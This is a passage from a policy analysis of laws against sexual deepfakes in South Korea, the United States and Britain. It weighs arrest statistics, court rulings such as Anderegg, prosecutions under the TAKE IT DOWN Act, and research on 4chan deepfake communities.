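| 28 August 2024 to 31 March 2025 | 963 arrests | 136 | Making, sharing, possessing or viewing; adult and child victims | 설 |
| November 2024 to October 2025 | 1,438 arrests | 120 | Deepfakes under the sexual crimes act, plus deepfake child abuse material | Financial News |
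| November 2024 to October 2025 | 1,827 offences | 152 | The same | Financial News |
| November 2024 to October 2025 | 1,553 offences | 129 | Deepfakes under the sexual crimes act only | Financial News |
| January to October 2025 | 1,603 offences | 160 | Apparently both kinds | 김 |
| January to July 2026 | 419 arrests | 60 | Not stated | ThreatCluster |
| January to October 2026 | 1,176 offences | 118 | Apparently both kinds | 김 |
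| 17 November 2025 to 31 October 2026 | 1,168 offences | 102 | Apparently the sexual crimes act only | 김 |

The 963 and 1,438 arrests cannot be added together, because the two periods overlap by five months.

The 2025 crackdown has two offence totals because two laws apply. The sexual crimes act covers 1,553 offences. The other 274 involved deepfake sexual material of children, and police recorded them under child exploitation material. The Korea Herald reported that police counted such cases under a second heading as well. But the four headings in the police breakdown add up to 4,413, the total number of online sexual offences, so no case can have been counted twice.

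The definitions for 2026 are inferred from the police counts. Police recorded 1,176 offences in ten months but only 1,168 in a longer period that includes those months, so the first figure must cover more kinds of offence. The same reasoning applies to the 1,603 offences recorded from January to October 2025, which exceed the 1,553 recorded under the narrower definition in a full year.

### Did arrests really halve?

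Arrests averaged 120 a month in the 2025 crackdown and 60 a month in the first seven months of 2026. The fall could mean that fewer people were committing the crime or that police were putting less effort into enforcement. But the 2026 total of 419 may exclude arrests over deepfakes of children, in which case the comparison exaggerates the fall.

The seven-month figure also covers too short a period. Police arrested 1,506 people for all online sexual crimes in the first six months of the 2026 crackdown, according to *사이버성폭력 사범 1506명 검거…절반이 10대* (장, 2026). The total had reached 3,430 by the end of October, so police made 1,924 arrests in the remaining five and a half months, a monthly rate about 40 percent higher. If deepfake arrests followed the same pattern, a count that ends in July misses much of the increase.

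Recorded offences give a better comparison. Under the broader definition, they fell 27 percent, from 1,603 between January and October 2025 to 1,176 in the same months of 2026. Under the narrower definition, they fell by a fifth to a quarter, depending on how one adjusts for the slightly shorter period. A change of definition therefore cannot explain the whole fall.

There is also little sign that police effort collapsed. Police arrested 3,430 people for online sexual crimes in the 2026 crackdown, compared with 3,557 in the previous one, and started more than three times as many undercover investigations. They recorded almost the same number of online sexual offences, 4,411 against 4,413, as illegal filming and other illegal sexual videos rose while deepfakes fell. However, police said they had concentrated on the operators of illegal sites, and 김 reports that they arrested 38. This may have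 left less time for individual deepfake cases, so a shift in effort could explain part of the fall in recorded deepfake offences.

### Deterrence, or a peak that passed?

The police believe they have deterred people. In June 2026 they attributed the fall to stricter rules and their own crackdown, which they said had made it clear that deepfake sex crimes are always punished. In November they also credited the wider government response.

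The 27 percent fall is evidence that something changed between 2025 and 2026, but it does not show the effect of the ban on viewing, which was in force throughout both periods. For the months just after the ban began, subtracting the January to October 2025 figure from the total for the whole crackdown leaves 224 recorded offences in November and December 2024, or 112 a month. The average rose to 160 a month in 2025, the first full year of the ban, then fell to 118 in 2026, close to its initial level.

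The rise does not show that the ban failed either, because more victims may have come forward, and possession and viewing now counted as offences. But reports to the police had already fallen sharply before the ban could have had much effect. The total for 2024 was 812 in late September. By late October it was 964, according to The Korea Times' *Police apprehend 506 suspects over deepfake sex crimes this year* (2024), an increase of 152 in about a month, compared with 367 reports in the first four weeks of the crackdown. The new act was in force for only the last ten days of that month. Publicity about a coming law can deter people early, as it seems to have done with French music piracy, but a wave of complaints after a scandal also tends to subside on its own.

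Even if deterrence explains the entire fall in 2026, several measures could have produced it. The amendment that made viewing a crime also raised the maximum sentences for making and distributing sexual deepfakes and removed the need to prove an intent to distribute. Undercover work expanded in 2025, and schools and police ran prevention campaigns. There is no comparable country or region to serve as a control. The figures may therefore support the South Korean response as a whole, but they cannot show how much the viewing offence contributed.

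### The images and the victims

If offenders had simply moved out of the police's sight, one would expect recorded offences to fall without a drop in the number of images. Figures from South Korea's media regulator are consistent with this. The Korea Herald's *No. of deepfake sex videos up for review exceeds last year's figure* (2026) reports that more than 17,000 deepfake sex videos were awaiting the regulator's review as of August 2026, already more than the figure for all of 2025. If both figures count videos that arrived during the year, the monthly rate rose by at least half.

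That number has its own weaknesses. A queue can grow because reviewers have slowed down. Monash Lens' *The paradox of digital safety* reports that more than 12,000 illegal sexual images were left waiting for removal when the regulator temporarily stopped work in mid-2024. The regulator also counts videos, while the police count offences. Moon reports that one 15-year-old boy made and distributed 590 deepfake videos of female celebrities. A few people like him, or creators abroad, could push the number of videos up even if fewer South Korean students made fakes of their classmates. 백 and 박 also raise the possibility that people will turn to AI images that portray a real person without altering an original picture of her. They argue that the current offence does not cover such images, so the police count would miss them even while they stayed online.

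The law's effect is unclear from the victim figures. The national support centre helped 1,807 people with deepfakes and similar fakes in 2024, of whom 97 percent were female and 92 percent were under 30. *Inside AI-powered fight against digital sex crimes* (Jung, 2026) gives a total of 10,637 people for 2025, but this includes victims of illegal filming and other digital sex crimes. Of the victims, 3,052 were 19 or younger, the first time that group had exceeded 3,000 (Jung, 2026, *Digital sex crimes against minors in Korea rise nearly 30-fold*). The government expanded the support system in April 2025, so some of the growth may reflect easier access to help.

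The education ministry surveyed students after the 2024 scandals. Three quarters said the school cases had made them anxious (86 percent of girls and 63 percent of boys). These figures are a useful baseline for anxiety, but they do not measure how many students had made, received or watched a deepfake.

### Arrests for viewing alone

Judging the viewing offence would require knowing how many people who had neither made nor shared anything were charged or convicted, and what sentences they received. The police announcements do not include this information. They group creators, distributors, buyers, possessors and viewers together, and press accounts of them give no separate total for possession or viewing alone.

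People accused of possession often face more serious accusations too. The police officer in Seoul is also accused of making and distributing deepfakes. The defendant in the Supreme Court case faced nine kinds of charge, including selling child abuse material for profit, with possession of deepfakes last on the list. These cases reached the news or the highest court because they were serious, so they may not be typical. But they show that a possession offence can help prosecutors without much affecting ordinary viewers. It may let prosecutors add a charge against a creator, or convict someone when they cannot prove who made the files.

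Without separate figures, nobody can estimate how likely a viewer is to be punished or how severe the punishment would be. The existing totals cannot show whether police mostly pursue collectors with thousands of files, customers who order fakes, or people who watched one video. They also cannot show whether courts imprison or fine viewers, or whether prosecutors often drop such cases.

The totals still put a rough upper limit on how many viewers were arrested. Police arrested 1,438 people in the year to October 2025, and the 15-year-old's three Telegram channels alone had more than 800 users. Even if everyone arrested had only been a viewer, the total would be less than twice the number of users in those channels. An ordinary viewer's risk of arrest was therefore probably very low, though viewers may have thought it was higher because police publicly warned that viewing was a crime.

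### When most suspects are teenagers

Teenagers made up 80 percent of the people arrested for deepfake sex crimes from January to late September 2024. Their share was just under 70 percent in the seven months to March 2025 and 62 percent in the year to October 2025. 성 (2026) reports in *사이버성폭력 피의자 절반 가까이가 10대…딥페이크는 60% 육박* that it was 59.5 percent in the 2026 crackdown. The decline might mean that teenagers responded more strongly than adults to the law or to lessons at school, or that undercover work and the new possession offence led to more arrests of adult men, but we can't tell which from the shares alone.

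The three-year maximum has little relevance for many of these suspects because of their age. Of the 669 teenagers arrested between August 2024 and March 2025, 72 were under 14, the age of criminal responsibility. In July 2026, police south of Seoul dealt with eight boys who had made and shared deepfakes of girls at their middle school, with ten known victims. They sent the four who were under 14 to the juvenile division of a court and the other four to prosecutors, according to 서울신문's *같은 학교 여학생 사진으로 음란물 제작…중학생 8명 송치* (2026). Many suspects aged 14 or over also go through the juvenile justice system.

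The American research that Nagin reviewed gives another reason for doubt, since young people in Florida hardly changed their behaviour when they became subject to heavier adult sentences. A penalty also cannot deter someone who does not think it applies. Cho Seung-no, who leads a cybercrime investigation team in Seoul, said that many young suspects treated deepfakes as entertainment to share with friends and did not realise they had committed a serious offence. But 백 and 박 conclude from the education ministry's survey that young people generally know that digital sex crimes are wrong and harmful. Both may be right, since the survey covered students in general and Cho was describing suspects.

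When students were asked what was needed for prevention, 85.5 percent chose education and 79.8 percent chose quick and certain punishment. For a teenager, punishment need not involve prison. When police investigated a high-school student in 2026 for making deepfakes of three classmates, they did not detain the student, but a school committee ordered a transfer to another school, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Teenager Referred to Prosecutors for Producing and Distributing Deepfake Sexual Crime Content*. A 15-year-old may find a transfer easier to imagine than a three-year sentence. Such punishment still depends on somebody finding out, which is more likely to happen through a classmate who receives a fake and reports it than through a police officer searching for people who watched.

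## When may the state punish private possession?

South Korea punishes people for keeping a sexual deepfake on their own phone, even if they never show it to anyone. An American legislature that copied this offence would have to defend it under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Three Supreme Court decisions limit when the state may punish private possession, and in August 2026 a federal appeals court applied them to AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

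### Three decisions about what people may keep

The first decision, *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), concerned a man convicted of possessing three reels of obscene film that investigators had found in his home. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction, according to Middle Tennessee State University's *Stanley v. Georgia*. Georgia had argued that it could protect people's minds from obscenity. Justice Thurgood Marshall answered that the books and films a person enjoys alone at home are none of the government's concern. The right to possess such films applied only in the home, so Georgia could still punish anyone who sold them.

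In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court let states ban the sale of sexual images of children even when the images were not legally obscene, because making them involved abusing a child. *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) extended that reasoning to possession. Police had found four sexually explicit photographs of a teenage boy, or possibly two, in Clyde Osborne's home. The Court ordered a new trial because the jury instructions had left out part of the offence, but it upheld the ban on possession. It said that Ohio, unlike Georgia, was protecting children rather than trying to control a man's thoughts.

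The Court gave three reasons. First, punishing possession should reduce demand and therefore production. Much of the market had gone underground, where the police had trouble reaching producers and sellers. Second, the images were a lasting record of abuse that could keep harming the child for years, and a ban encouraged owners to destroy them. Third, there was evidence that abusers showed such images to other children to draw them into sexual activity.

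*Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) tested whether those reasons still applied when there was no child. A 1996 federal law had banned any image that "appears to be" of a minor in a sexual act, including wholly computer-made images, whether or not they were obscene. A trade association for the adult-entertainment industry challenged the law and won. The Court held that its earlier decisions rested on harm to the children in the pictures, and then rejected the government's other four arguments:

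- **Abusers could use the images to seduce children.** The government cannot ban material for adults because a child might see it.
- **The images encourage paedophiles to offend.** The government had shown only a remote connection between the images and any abuse.
- **They sustain the market for real abuse images.** If the two were interchangeable, few producers would risk prosecution by abusing a real child.
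- **They make real images harder to prosecute.** The government cannot suppress lawful speech in order to suppress unlawful speech.

The Court did not rule on pictures altered from photographs of real children, which it considered closer to real abuse images. In 2003, Congress then passed a narrower law that covers images of children who do not exist, but only if the images are obscene. *Stanley* had protected possession of obscene films at home, and *Osborne* had removed that protection for images of real children, but neither decision dealt with obscene images of children who do not exist.

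### The Anderegg case

In *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), the Seventh Circuit considered when the state may punish private possession. In October 2023, Instagram's parent company, Meta, reported that a user had sent what looked like AI-generated CSAM to a minor's account. According to The Independent, the recipient was a 15-year-old boy. In the messages, the user explained how he had made the images with a text-to-image model. Police traced the account to Steven Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin, and searched his home and devices. The government alleges that he had generated hundreds of photorealistic sexual images of young children on his own laptop.

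Prosecutors charged Anderegg under the 2003 law with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images of minors, and separately with transferring obscene material to someone under 16. They conceded that the images in the charges did not depict a real child and that nobody could link them to one. The district judge dismissed the possession charge but let the other three stand, and the government appealed the dismissal.

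On 25 August 2026 three judges unanimously affirmed the lower court's ruling. Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) reproduces their full opinion, in which they first consider whether *Stanley* covered the case. The government argued that Anderegg's laptop and the software he downloaded had crossed state lines, but the judges replied that the films in *Stanley* almost certainly had too. The government also argued that *Stanley* protected only obscene material about adults. The judges read the decision as depending on where the material was, regardless of what it showed.

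The judges then asked whether the government had a reason strong enough to override the right, as it had in *Osborne*. The government cited the danger of grooming, the risk that such images make abuse seem normal, the market for real images and the difficulty of telling real images from synthetic ones. The judges found that the Supreme Court had rejected all four reasons in 2002. They expressed misgivings about applying such an old decision to current image generators, but held that only the Supreme Court could change it.

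This last step is open to challenge. In 2002 the Supreme Court considered whether those reasons could justify a ban that also reached lawful speech, including speech outside the home. The 2003 law covers only obscenity, which the First Amendment does not protect in public, so reasons too weak to justify the earlier ban might still justify this one. But *Stanley* protected the owner of the films even though they were obscene, and the government gave the appeals court no new evidence that synthetic images lead to abuse.

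Judge John Lee wrote the opinion and a separate one asking the Supreme Court for guidance. Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must in the Age of GenAI*, also called on the justices to clarify the law. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that the government had sought a rehearing or asked the Supreme Court to take the case. The usual 90-day limit for petitioning the Court ran out on 23 November, but a justice can extend it, and a request for rehearing would restart it.

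### What prosecutors can still charge

The production, distribution and transfer charges stand because the district judge refused to dismiss them and the government's appeal did not concern them. The distribution and transfer charges are easier to defend, since *Stanley* does not give anyone a right to send obscene material to others. The production charge is less certain because Anderegg allegedly made the images in the same home where he kept them. If a jury convicts him, he can ask an appeals court whether *Stanley* also protects making them there.

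For now the ruling protects less than it may seem to, because someone who generates an image can still face a production charge, and someone who downloads one can face a charge for receiving it. The Supreme Court held in the 1970s that people have no right to import obscene material or carry it across state lines, even for private use, and in 2008 another appeals court upheld a conviction for receiving obscene cartoons of children by computer. For prosecutors, losing the possession charge mainly means that they also have to prove how the file got onto the laptop.

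The ruling also leaves state laws in place. In February 2026, prosecutors in Waukesha County, Wisconsin, charged an Illinois man with three counts of possession under a state law that covers virtual images (Ramirez 2026, *Illinois man charged under Wisconsin AI child porn law*). His lawyer raised constitutional objections. Wisconsin's courts must follow the same Supreme Court precedents as the Seventh Circuit, though they need not follow the Seventh Circuit itself.

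In March, the Supreme Court received another request to review the 2003 law. Hall and Carpenter (2026), in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, asked it to decide whether the law can apply to a hand-drawn cartoon on their client's computer. But their client was convicted of possession with intent to distribute, so even a ruling in his favour might not settle what people can keep for themselves.

### Britain and South Korea

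Anderegg's argument would not work in England and Wales. The Criminal Justice Act 1988 makes it a crime to possess an indecent photograph or "pseudo-photograph" of a child, and an image qualifies if the main impression is that the person shown is a child. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the child exists or that the image is obscene, and keeping it at home is no defence. Gullon-Scott (2026), in *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive In Britain*, attributes the difference to an American constitutional framework with no real British counterpart. British human rights law protects privacy and expression but allows proportionate limits on both.

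South Korea may go further and punish people for keeping realistic sexual images of adults who do not exist. A district court in Goyang acquitted a man accused of sharing AI-generated images of nude women in a Telegram chat room. His lawyer said the women were virtual, and the court found that the evidence did not establish whether there were any real victims. Jung (2026), in *Korea moves to criminalize AI-generated sexual content of fictional people*, describes a bill that Huh Young and nine other ruling party members introduced after the acquittal. It covers sexually explicit AI images of a fictional person whom viewers could mistake for a real one. Creators and distributors would face up to seven years in prison or a fine of 50 million won. People who possess, buy, store or watch the images would face up to three years in prison or a fine of 30 million won. By August 2026 the bill had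 reached a National Assembly subcommittee.

The Goyang case was about distribution, so a ban on sharing such images would have closed the gap it exposed. The bill's sponsors chose to cover viewers as well.

| Image kept at home | US federal law | England and Wales | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a real child | Crime | Crime | Crime |
| AI image of an identifiable real child | Crime, though the Supreme Court left the question open in 2002 | Crime | Crime |
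| Realistic AI image of an invented child | Crime on paper if obscene; protected in *Anderegg* | Crime | Crime if clearly recognisable as a child |
| Sexual deepfake of an adult | No offence | No offence | Crime |
| Realistic AI image of an invented adult | No offence | Usually no offence | No offence yet; the bill would create one |

### Harm to the person in the picture

The simplest argument for a possession offence when an image shows a real person is that she is harmed each time it is viewed. *Osborne* relied partly on this. A woman may dread meeting people who have watched a sexual deepfake of her, even though it records no actual abuse.

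It is less clear how much harm one more viewer does. If 5,000 people have already seen a video of a woman, the next may make no noticeable difference to her, and she may never learn of a copy on a stranger's laptop. Supporters of a possession offence can reply that her distress is the sum of those 5,000 small contributions. They can also say that using her body this way wrongs her even if she never finds out, as secretly filming her would. There is also a risk of exposure, since a man who makes a fake nude of a former colleague may mean to keep it private, but a thief, a repair shop or a flatmate may find it.

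These arguments could help an American state defend a ban on possessing sexual deepfakes of adults. The state could cite one of *Osborne*'s reasons, the continuing harm to a real person, but not the need to stop the abuse of children during production. The Supreme Court has not said whether continuing harm alone would be enough.

None of this applies to an image of nobody. A law against possessing one has to rest on harm to other people.

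### Demand, abuse and training data

Possession could cause such harm by increasing demand, but someone who generates images for himself pays no producer. The Supreme Court even suggested in 2002 that synthetic images might displace real ones. But that assumes producers abuse children only to make images to sell. Some people abuse children because they want to, whether or not they record it, so cheap substitutes would not stop them.

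Another possible harm is that viewers go on to abuse children themselves. The Seventh Circuit judges reviewed some of the research and found it inconclusive. A 2021 study by the US Sentencing Commission found that 43.9 percent of people sentenced for possessing child abuse images had engaged in aggravating conduct before or during the offence. That figure covers only people whom the authorities caught, and it does not show that the images caused the conduct. In 2012 the commission reported that most research had not found that viewing alone causes people to commit sex offences. Both reports covered child abuse images in general and came out before AI CSAM was common.

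PACT's *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM is Constitutionally Protected* (2026), a statement by a child-protection group, raises an objection that the Court could not have considered in 2002, that image models depend on the existing pictures they were trained on. Judge Lee noted that researchers had found hundreds of child abuse images in a major training dataset, and suggested that a market for AI CSAM might therefore increase demand for real images to train on. If it does, *Osborne*'s reasoning about demand would apply again. Abuse images in an old dataset are a good reason to regulate developers, but punishing a viewer years later does not remove them. Lee's argument about demand would require proof that people gather or produce abuse images to train better models, and the record in *Anderegg* contained none.

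### When nobody can tell real from synthetic

Investigators object to protecting synthetic images because looking for invented children takes time away from looking for real ones. In another Wisconsin case, a detective went through more than 13,000 files that Amazon had provided and found thousands of cartoon-like images. The complaint, quoted by WTAQ, adds that some images "were hard to distinguish if they were AI generated" or showed real, unidentified victims. That impression came from a brief look, and a forensic examination might have resolved some of the uncertain cases.

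A defendant may also claim that a photograph of a real child is synthetic, or alter it to look synthetic. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in 2002 that if such tactics began to defeat prosecutions, the government might be entitled to ban some narrow category of lawful images. Evidence that this has happened would therefore matter a great deal. Lee's separate opinion cites growing burdens on investigators and the risk of disguised photographs, but no failed prosecutions.

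The argument is also limited, since it justifies banning only images that people could mistake for photographs. South Korea's bill stays within that limit but applies the argument to adults, where the drawbacks of a ban are greater. Almost no realistic sexual image of a child is innocent, so a ban on synthetic ones would cover little that anyone should want to protect. But many sexual images of adults are consensual, and a ban on fictional ones would punish people for watching something that may have harmed nobody.

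### Privacy, thought and accidents

Opponents of possession offences start from the idea behind *Stanley*, that punishing people for what they look at in private is close to punishing them for what they think. A man commits no crime by imagining a colleague naked. A sexual deepfake differs from his fantasy because other people can see, copy and steal the file. That difference matters much less when the person depicted is invented, because no real person is exposed if the file leaks.

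Enforcement also burdens people who have done nothing wrong. Police can rarely prove private possession without searching a home, a phone or an online account, and some of those searches will find nothing illegal. *Child Pornography and the Right to Privacy*, a law article, criticized *Osborne* on this ground, arguing that it significantly eroded both free speech and protection against searches. *Anderegg* leaves open whether an online storage account, where many people now keep their pictures, counts as part of the home. The judges did not need to decide this because Anderegg's images were on a laptop in his house.

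Accidents are a bigger problem for laws against viewing than for laws against possession. A person in a group chat may not know what a video is until it starts to play, and some apps save incoming files automatically. A possession law can allow for this by giving people time to delete the file. In England and Wales, someone who received an image without asking for it has a defence if they did not keep it for an unreasonable time. The 2003 American law gives a defence to people who had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed or reported them. A viewing law cannot offer this time, so it has to depend almost entirely on what the viewer knew.

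### Proving what the viewer knew

Prosecutors have to show that the defendant knew the file was there, and usually that he knew what kind of image it was. They may be able to prove one but not the other. In *Osborne*, the Supreme Court upheld Ohio's law partly because the state's courts required at least recklessness, meaning roughly that the person knew of a risk and ignored it.

For AI CSAM, the image itself often proves most of this, because anyone who opens it can see that it shows a child. But a sexual deepfake of an adult may not reveal whether the person shown is real or consented. A man who saves a video of a woman he has never heard of may believe that she is a performer who agreed to appear, or that she does not exist. His ignorance would be harder to believe if the video had a caption with her full name and workplace, or if he had searched for her name or requested a fake of her.

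Knowledge is easier to prove against creators than viewers, because creators chose the photo or wrote the prompt. Anderegg had allegedly explained his method in writing. A law that requires full knowledge will therefore miss many ordinary viewers, while one that punishes carelessness would put people at risk for watching pornography whose origins they cannot check. Requiring recklessness is a reasonable compromise if there was a clear warning, such as a chat room that advertises fakes of members' classmates.

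### Proving who is in the picture

To prove an offence against a real person, prosecutors must also show that the image depicts one. The easiest evidence is the original photo, but a viewer may never have had it. A generator can also produce a likeness without altering any particular picture, so 백 and 박 doubt that South Korea's current offence covers images made this way.

Resemblance alone is weak evidence that an image depicts a particular person. As a made-up example, suppose one woman in 100,000 looks enough like the face in an image that her friends would recognise her in it. In a country with 25 million women, 250 would fit. A prosecutor needs evidence that identifies one of them, such as a name in the caption or file, a distinctive tattoo, or messages in which the creator says whom the image is meant to depict.

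Legislators can choose how to test whether an image depicts a real person. If the test is whether the creator intended to depict that person, a poor likeness is enough, but the police need the creator or the creator's records. If the test is whether people who know the person would recognise them, the law follows the harm more closely, but an accidental likeness could make an innocent image illegal. Dropping the requirement that the image depict a real person, as South Korea's bill would, removes the problem of proof because the law would then apply whether or not there is a victim.

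## Does punishing the people who make and post the images deter them?

Laws aimed at creators avoid much of the difficulty of proving what a viewer knew. Some make it a crime just to create a sexual deepfake, while others apply only if the creator also shares it.

### Making and posting

Parliament first criminalised posting the images. *Commencement of offences relating to the creation of deepfake intimate images* (Davies-Jones, 2026), a minister's letter to a parliamentary committee, describes the law as of January 2026. Sharing an intimate image of an adult without consent, including a deepfake, was already a crime, as was threatening to share one. But making a sexual deepfake of an adult and keeping it was still legal.

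Section 138 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* closed that gap on 6 February 2026. Prosecutors must show that the defendant intentionally created what looks like a photograph or film of a real adult in an intimate state, that the adult did not consent, and that the defendant did not reasonably believe they had consented. A reasonable excuse is a defence, but the defendant must prove it. The maximum penalty is six months in prison, a fine or both, and courts can also confiscate the images and the devices holding them. Victims may take a long time to discover an image, so prosecutors can bring a charge up to three years after the offence, provided they do so within six months of having enough evidence.

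Texas has also made production a crime in itself, under a 2025 act, SB 441. The criminal part of the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act covers only publication and threats to publish. It applies to anyone who uses an online service to knowingly publish a "digital forgery", meaning a computer-made intimate image of an identifiable person. Beck's *Fake Images and Real Victims* gives the maximum sentences as two years if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a minor.

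If police find a fake on a suspect's phone, a creation offence means they do not have to prove who posted it or wait for him to post it. But the offence adds little to the chance of catching someone who keeps the image to himself, because nobody else has seen it and could complain. Suppose, to invent a figure, that police catch one in every 1,000 people who make a deepfake and keep it, and that each gets the full six months. The expected penalty is then a little over four hours in prison. Such a person might be more afraid of losing his job or marriage, but the low chance of being caught reduces that threat in the same proportion. Whichever law applies, police usually cannot investigate until someone shares the image or they search a device for another reason.

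### Charges and police cases

No national total of charges or convictions under the British creation offence appears to be public yet. When asked how many cases it had handled since June 2025, one English force, Cleveland Police (2026), replied on 2 February that it held no figures because it had no specific crime type for deepfakes, but would start recording them on 6 February. At least in that force, later counts will have no baseline, which makes the offence harder to evaluate.

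American federal prosecutors had charged at least three people with publishing deepfakes by July 2026, fourteen months after the TAKE IT DOWN Act became law. Two were arrested in May. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges in *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography* that they posted thousands of images and videos of celebrities, politicians and acquaintances. According to Beck, one man's page had 2.1 million visits, and the other published about 113 albums showing at least 50 women, with some of the images made from high-school yearbook photos.

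The count of three federal deepfake cases is too low because prosecutors also use older laws. WSB-TV's *Man indicted in AI-fueled cyberstalking scheme targeting Georgia college student* (2026) describes a case in which the defendant allegedly used fake accounts, racist messages and AI-made nudes against one woman. A cyberstalking charge can cover a whole campaign of harassment, not just the part that the newer offence covers.

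Police in Japan handled 123 cases of sexual deepfakes of children in the first half of 2026, compared with 60 in the first half of 2025 and 114 in all of 2025, according to Jiji Press' *Child Sexual Deepfakes More than Double in Japan in 1st Half* (2026). Jiji Press links the rise to the spread and improvement of generative AI, though more victims may also be going to the police.

None of these figures shows what share of reports leads to a charge. South Korea's come closest, with 79 arrests for every 100 offences recorded in the year to October 2025. But one suspect may account for many offences, or several suspects for one, and the police figures do not show how many of those arrested were later charged. The figures also exclude unreported offences.

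### Fifteen years for James Strahler

In September 2026 a federal court in Ohio sentenced James Strahler to 15 years, the first sentence for someone convicted under the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Prosecutors said his crimes involved real images, AI-generated images and threats of violence (Cole, 2026, *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*).

Strahler had pleaded guilty in April to cyberstalking, producing obscene images of child sexual abuse and publishing digital forgeries. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material* says he harassed at least six women between December 2024 and June 2025. He sent one woman's co-workers AI-made videos of her having sex with her father. He threatened rape, and he told victims' mothers he would circulate explicit images of their daughters unless they sent him nude photos.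 He also put the faces of local boys into sexual videos and posted more than 700 images to a site dedicated to child sexual abuse.

Beck reports that the indictment included a single charge of publishing digital forgeries. That charge carries at most three years in prison, so it can account for no more than a fifth of the sentence. It also covered little of the campaign, because the act became law on 19 May 2025 and federal authorities arrested Strahler in June.

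Other cases help show what courts are punishing. The U.S. Department of Justice reports two more American sentences in *Hilliard man sentenced to 14 years in prison* and *Washington County Man Sentenced to Five Years’ Imprisonment* (2026). For South Korea, *SM Entertainment Says 12 Deepfake Offenders Got Prison Terms* (Kang, 2026) relays a music company's statement about people who targeted its singers, and the OECD's *Deepfake Creator Jailed for AI-Generated Sexual Content Targeting K-pop Group aespa*, a machine-written summary, describes a seller's case.

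| Case | Conduct | Prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Strahler, Ohio | Deepfakes of adults, cyberstalking, obscene images of children | 15 years |
| Another Ohio man | Distributing real child abuse images and making sexual images from photos and videos of real children | 14 years |
| Utah man | Possessing digitally altered child abuse images | 5 years |
| 12 people in South Korea | Sexual deepfakes of one company's singers | 2.5 to 4 years |
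| A seller in South Korea | Making and selling deepfakes of two singers | 2.5 years |

The longest terms all involve images of children. The South Korean cases come closest to showing what sentences offenders get for sexual deepfakes of adults alone. They are probably not typical, because the company collected evidence, filed complaints and hired an American law firm. An ordinary woman whose classmate made one image of her has no such help. Still, each offender in the South Korean cases received at least five times the British maximum for creating a sexual deepfake.

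Strahler's case also shows that an early arrest and a protection order can fail to stop the abuse. Local police questioned him in January 2025, two days after the first woman went to them, and he admitted sending the messages. They arrested him, and a protection order barred him from contacting her. About three months later, the images started reaching her co-workers. However, the behavior of one obsessive man is weak evidence of how the public responds to the law.

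### Posting after the federal law passed

If the TAKE IT DOWN Act deterred people from posting deepfakes, posting should have fallen once it was clear that the bill would become law. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, tested this by counting weekly posts on three sites, including the anonymous forum 4chan, from November 2024 to September 2025. They compared each deepfake section with a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of other pornography sections on the same site that had followed the same trend beforehand. The estimated effect is the gap between the two after the House of Representatives passed the bill on 28 April 2025.

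Posting on the three sites showed no sustained fall. One site's deepfake section gained an average of 737 posts and 111 newly active contributors a week relative to its control. A 4chan board for requests gained about 3,300 posts a week. On the third site, posts labelled as AI-generated rose by about 103 a week, while those labelled "fakes" or "celebrities" did not change significantly.

The study does not show that the law encouraged posting. A large deepfake site closed a week after the vote, and its users may have moved to these three, so posting could have risen there while falling overall. Better image generators could also have increased AI posts, and ordinary pornography sections would not have reflected that. On the first site the rise had begun by mid-March, well before the vote. The results are evidence against a large, immediate drop on the sites studied. The data end six months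 before Strahler's guilty plea, so they cannot show whether convictions have changed anything since.

French music buyers, by contrast, seem to have responded to an anti-piracy law before anyone was punished under it. Comments on 4chan suggest one reason for the difference, which is that some users there had heard of the deepfake laws but did not expect to be punished. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) paraphrases an exchange from October 2025 in which one user asks whether the new American law has led to arrests for posts, and another says no and points out that people still post celebrity deepfakes every day. A user discussing British law in August 2025 thought celebrity deepfakes were still legal there. Making them was legal at the time, but sharing them was not. Other users moved their more extreme images to an encrypted messaging app because they believed the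 American law did not cover it. These are selected comments and not a survey.

### How forum members become creators

In the same study, Medeiros and colleagues examined how people learn to make the images. They collected 282,154 comments from a recurring 4chan thread and 78,308 posts and comments from six Reddit forums, all posted between June and November 2025. They labelled 400 of the 4chan comments by hand and trained software to sort the rest by role and activity. They worked only from the text and never viewed the images.

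On 4chan, makers shared generated images, and requesters asked for images, files or advice. Educators shared tools, linked to guides and answered technical questions. Makers wrote 80,856 posts, while educators wrote 3,659, which was 1.3 percent of the total. Most of the rest were conversation. People used Reddit mainly to advertise commercial nudifiers.

The software identified replies fulfilling only 62 of the 17,702 requests for images on the 4chan thread, or 0.4 percent. The true rate may be higher, because the software tended to miss activities rather than report ones that had not happened. Even so, many people who wanted an image evidently had a reason to learn to make their own.

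The researchers could follow only the 391 users who posted under a name. Of these, 172 shared generated images, and 71 of them had first appeared in another role, usually chatting about other users' images. Forty of those 71, or 56.3 percent, had dealt with an educator before they began sharing images. One asked for help training a model, got a link to a guide, and later posted a first image.

That route is plausible, but the percentage does not show that the lessons caused the change. Regular users talk to more people, including educators, and may also be the most likely to start making images. A better test would compare the percentage with that for the other 219 named users, who never shared a generated image. If 56 percent of them had also dealt with educators, contact with an educator would not predict whether a user shared one. Named users may also differ from the anonymous ones, who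 wrote more than 95 percent of the posts.

### Motive and the chance of being caught

Anonymity is one reason makers are hard to catch. On the 4chan thread, anonymous users wrote 94.5 percent of the posts by makers. Police can sometimes still identify a suspect who is careless. According to Beck, the FBI identified one of the men arrested in May 2026 by matching the profile picture on his pornography account to driving-licence records. That method does not work on someone who posts no picture of himself, and it is harder to use on someone abroad.

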